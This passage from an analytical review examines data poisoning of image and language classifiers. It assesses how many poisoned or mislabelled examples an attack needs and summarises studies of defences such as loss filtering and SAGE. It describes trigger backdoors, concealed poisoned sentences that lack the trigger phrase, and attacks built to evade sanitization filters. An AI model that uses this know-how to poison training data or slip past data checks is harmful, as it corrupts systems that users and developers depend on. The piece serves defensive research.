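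The effect of flipped labels depends on how many similar examples are labelled correctly. Suppose 6% of the X-rays in a collection come from patients under 20, and a tenth of those show clear pneumonia. A collection of 10,000 X-rays would contain 60 such pneumonia cases, and an attacker could turn their majority label to "healthy" by flipping 31. A collection of a million would contain 6,000, and the attacker would need to flip 3,001. Flipping 250 of those 6,000 would lower the score of a clear case only from 1 to about 0.96.

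In Abtahi's X-ray scenario, 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make a classifier miss pneumonia in particular groups of patients. Age or sex can't act as a rare trigger, because many thousands of correctly labelled images show the same kind of patient. An artificial mark could act as one, but the classifier would then miss pneumonia only in new X-rays that carried the mark.

Abtahi attributes the constant number of poisoned examples to repetition, since three to five passes through the data expose a network to 250 poisoned examples 750 to 1,250 times in total. But the network trains on each clean example just as often, so repetition alone doesn't favour the attacker. The attacker's advantage depends on whether the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones.

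The claim is therefore credible for rare triggers in language models, plausible for rare triggers in medical images, and wrong as a general rule for label flips. Even for triggers, an exact range is doubtful, because the number of poisoned examples needed presumably depends on how conspicuous the trigger is and how long training lasts.

### Filters and the attacks that evade them

Abtahi writes that carefully made poisoned examples "pass all standard quality checks". Experiments with defences have had more mixed results, though the early ones were discouraging.

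*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five automatic filters that remove unusual examples before training, a common defence at the time. Two measured an example's distance from the average of its class, and a third measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. Of the other two, one looked for examples that fitted the general pattern of the data badly, and the other for examples that a trained model fitted badly. Existing attacks failed against these filters, but new attacks designed to evade them succeeded. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

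Poisoned examples can sometimes pass both checks if an attacker coordinates them. An isolated strange example stands out, but several placed close together make one another look normal. A model trained on them may also fit them well, so looking for hard-to-fit examples may miss them too.

The attackers in these experiments had a strong advantage because they knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's procedure. The classifiers were linear, and errors on that scale would alarm anyone with trustworthy test labels. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters and note that some of the poisoned examples might still look odd to a human expert. Their results suggest that testing a filter only against attackers who don't try to evade it gives weak evidence that it works.

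*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoned sentences that do not contain the trigger phrase, so searching the training data for the phrase would not find them. With fifty such sentences in its training data, a sentiment classifier labelled 49% of negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 points.

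The poisoned sentences were often ungrammatical, so Wallace and colleagues tried to detect them by using a language model to rank 6,970 training sentences by how improbable their wording was. Checking the top 622 would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences. Many genuine sentences from film reviews are also oddly worded.

A second ranking ordered the training sentences by their distance from the misclassified test sentences, as measured inside the classifier. A defender using it had to check 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the set, to find 42 of the 50 poisoned sentences. The method also works only if the defender already knows which phrase the attacker chose. For the same number of sentences checked, both rankings turned up about four times as many poisoned sentences as random sampling would have, but they still required checking more than 30 sentences for each poisoned one found.

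Wan and colleagues returned to filtering by training loss in 2023. An example's loss is the −log p term from active label cleaning, which is high when the model gives the example's label a low probability. They removed the examples with the highest loss and trained a new model on the rest. They compared this filter with two more cautious ways of training, testing each method against 100 mislabelled examples.

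| Defence | Texts with the phrase that the model got wrong | Reported loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Train ten passes with smaller adjustments | 29.9% | 8.0% |

All three helped, but they had drawbacks that would affect a platform even if nobody had attacked it. The filter removed half of the poisoned examples along with roughly 270 good ones.

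The filter's success also depends heavily on how long the model has trained. The figures in the table come from a model that had made two passes through the data. With a model that had made six, catching half of the poisoned examples required removing 53.2% of the training set, slightly worse than removing examples at random. By then the model had learned the false labels and no longer gave them low probability. A defender can't easily tell how many passes are best, because measuring the filter's success requires already knowing which examples are poisoned.

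Wan and colleagues had chosen their poisoned examples partly because a similar model predicted their labels poorly, which made the examples effective but also easier to filter. Koh and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can design examples with a low loss, meaning that the model predicts their labels well. In the 2018 experiments, stronger regularisation (a standard way to stop a model from fitting individual examples closely) sometimes made the classifiers more vulnerable.

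### Cleaning data from a few confirmed examples

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a handful of training images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10 there were 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on other photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers. SAGE then compares every remaining training image with the 22:

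score = Σ exp(τs) g / Σ exp(τs)

Both sums run over the confirmed images. Here s is the similarity between the two images (at most 1), g is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. The method removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

For instance, suppose τ is 13, close to one of the values Han and colleagues report, and an image has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.90, its score is 0.57 and the method removes it. If that similarity is 0.85, its score is 0.41 and the method keeps it. The calculation doesn't use the given label, so a correct label doesn't help the attacker avoid detection.

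All the poisoned images in the experiments were correctly labelled. In attacks aimed at a single test image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence, and in at most one trial out of 20 after the removal.

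Triggers were harder to remove. In these tests, the attacker had altered 1% of the training set.

| Trigger attack | Success without defence | Success after SAGE | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

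A backdoor that still works 46% of the time is a serious weakness. FLARE, another method, reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 10% or less, but the resulting classifiers were only 46% to 55% accurate.

It is hard to tell how much SAGE reduces ordinary accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 5.1 points after SAGE removed fewer than 2% of the images. Another defence removed about 205 images in the same test and accuracy fell just as much, so most of the fall probably comes from a difference in how the experimenters trained the defended and undefended networks. SAGE needs little computing time. Training the comparison network takes about 30 minutes and is done only once, and checking 50,000 images then takes four minutes.

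Finding the two confirmed poisoned images may take far more work. If 1% of a collection is poisoned and inspectors recognise only 14% of the poisoned images, as in the Meta-Sift study, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two. If only 250 images in a million are poisoned, they would have to look at around 57,000. SAGE is therefore better suited to a developer who already has evidence of an attack, for example from investigating a suspicious error, than to one who only wants to know whether an attack has happened.

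SAGE's results also depend on how the clean images are chosen. It removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the same number from each class, but roughly 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked at random. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, although successful attacks still fell from six of 20 trials to two.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who tries to evade it. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two confirmed examples would no longer represent the rest, though this would probably weaken each image's effect. They also warn that SAGE may work less well on medical images, because its comparison network was trained on ordinary photographs. Before relying on it, a hospital would have to plant altered scans in a copy of its own data and see how many SAGE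 finds.
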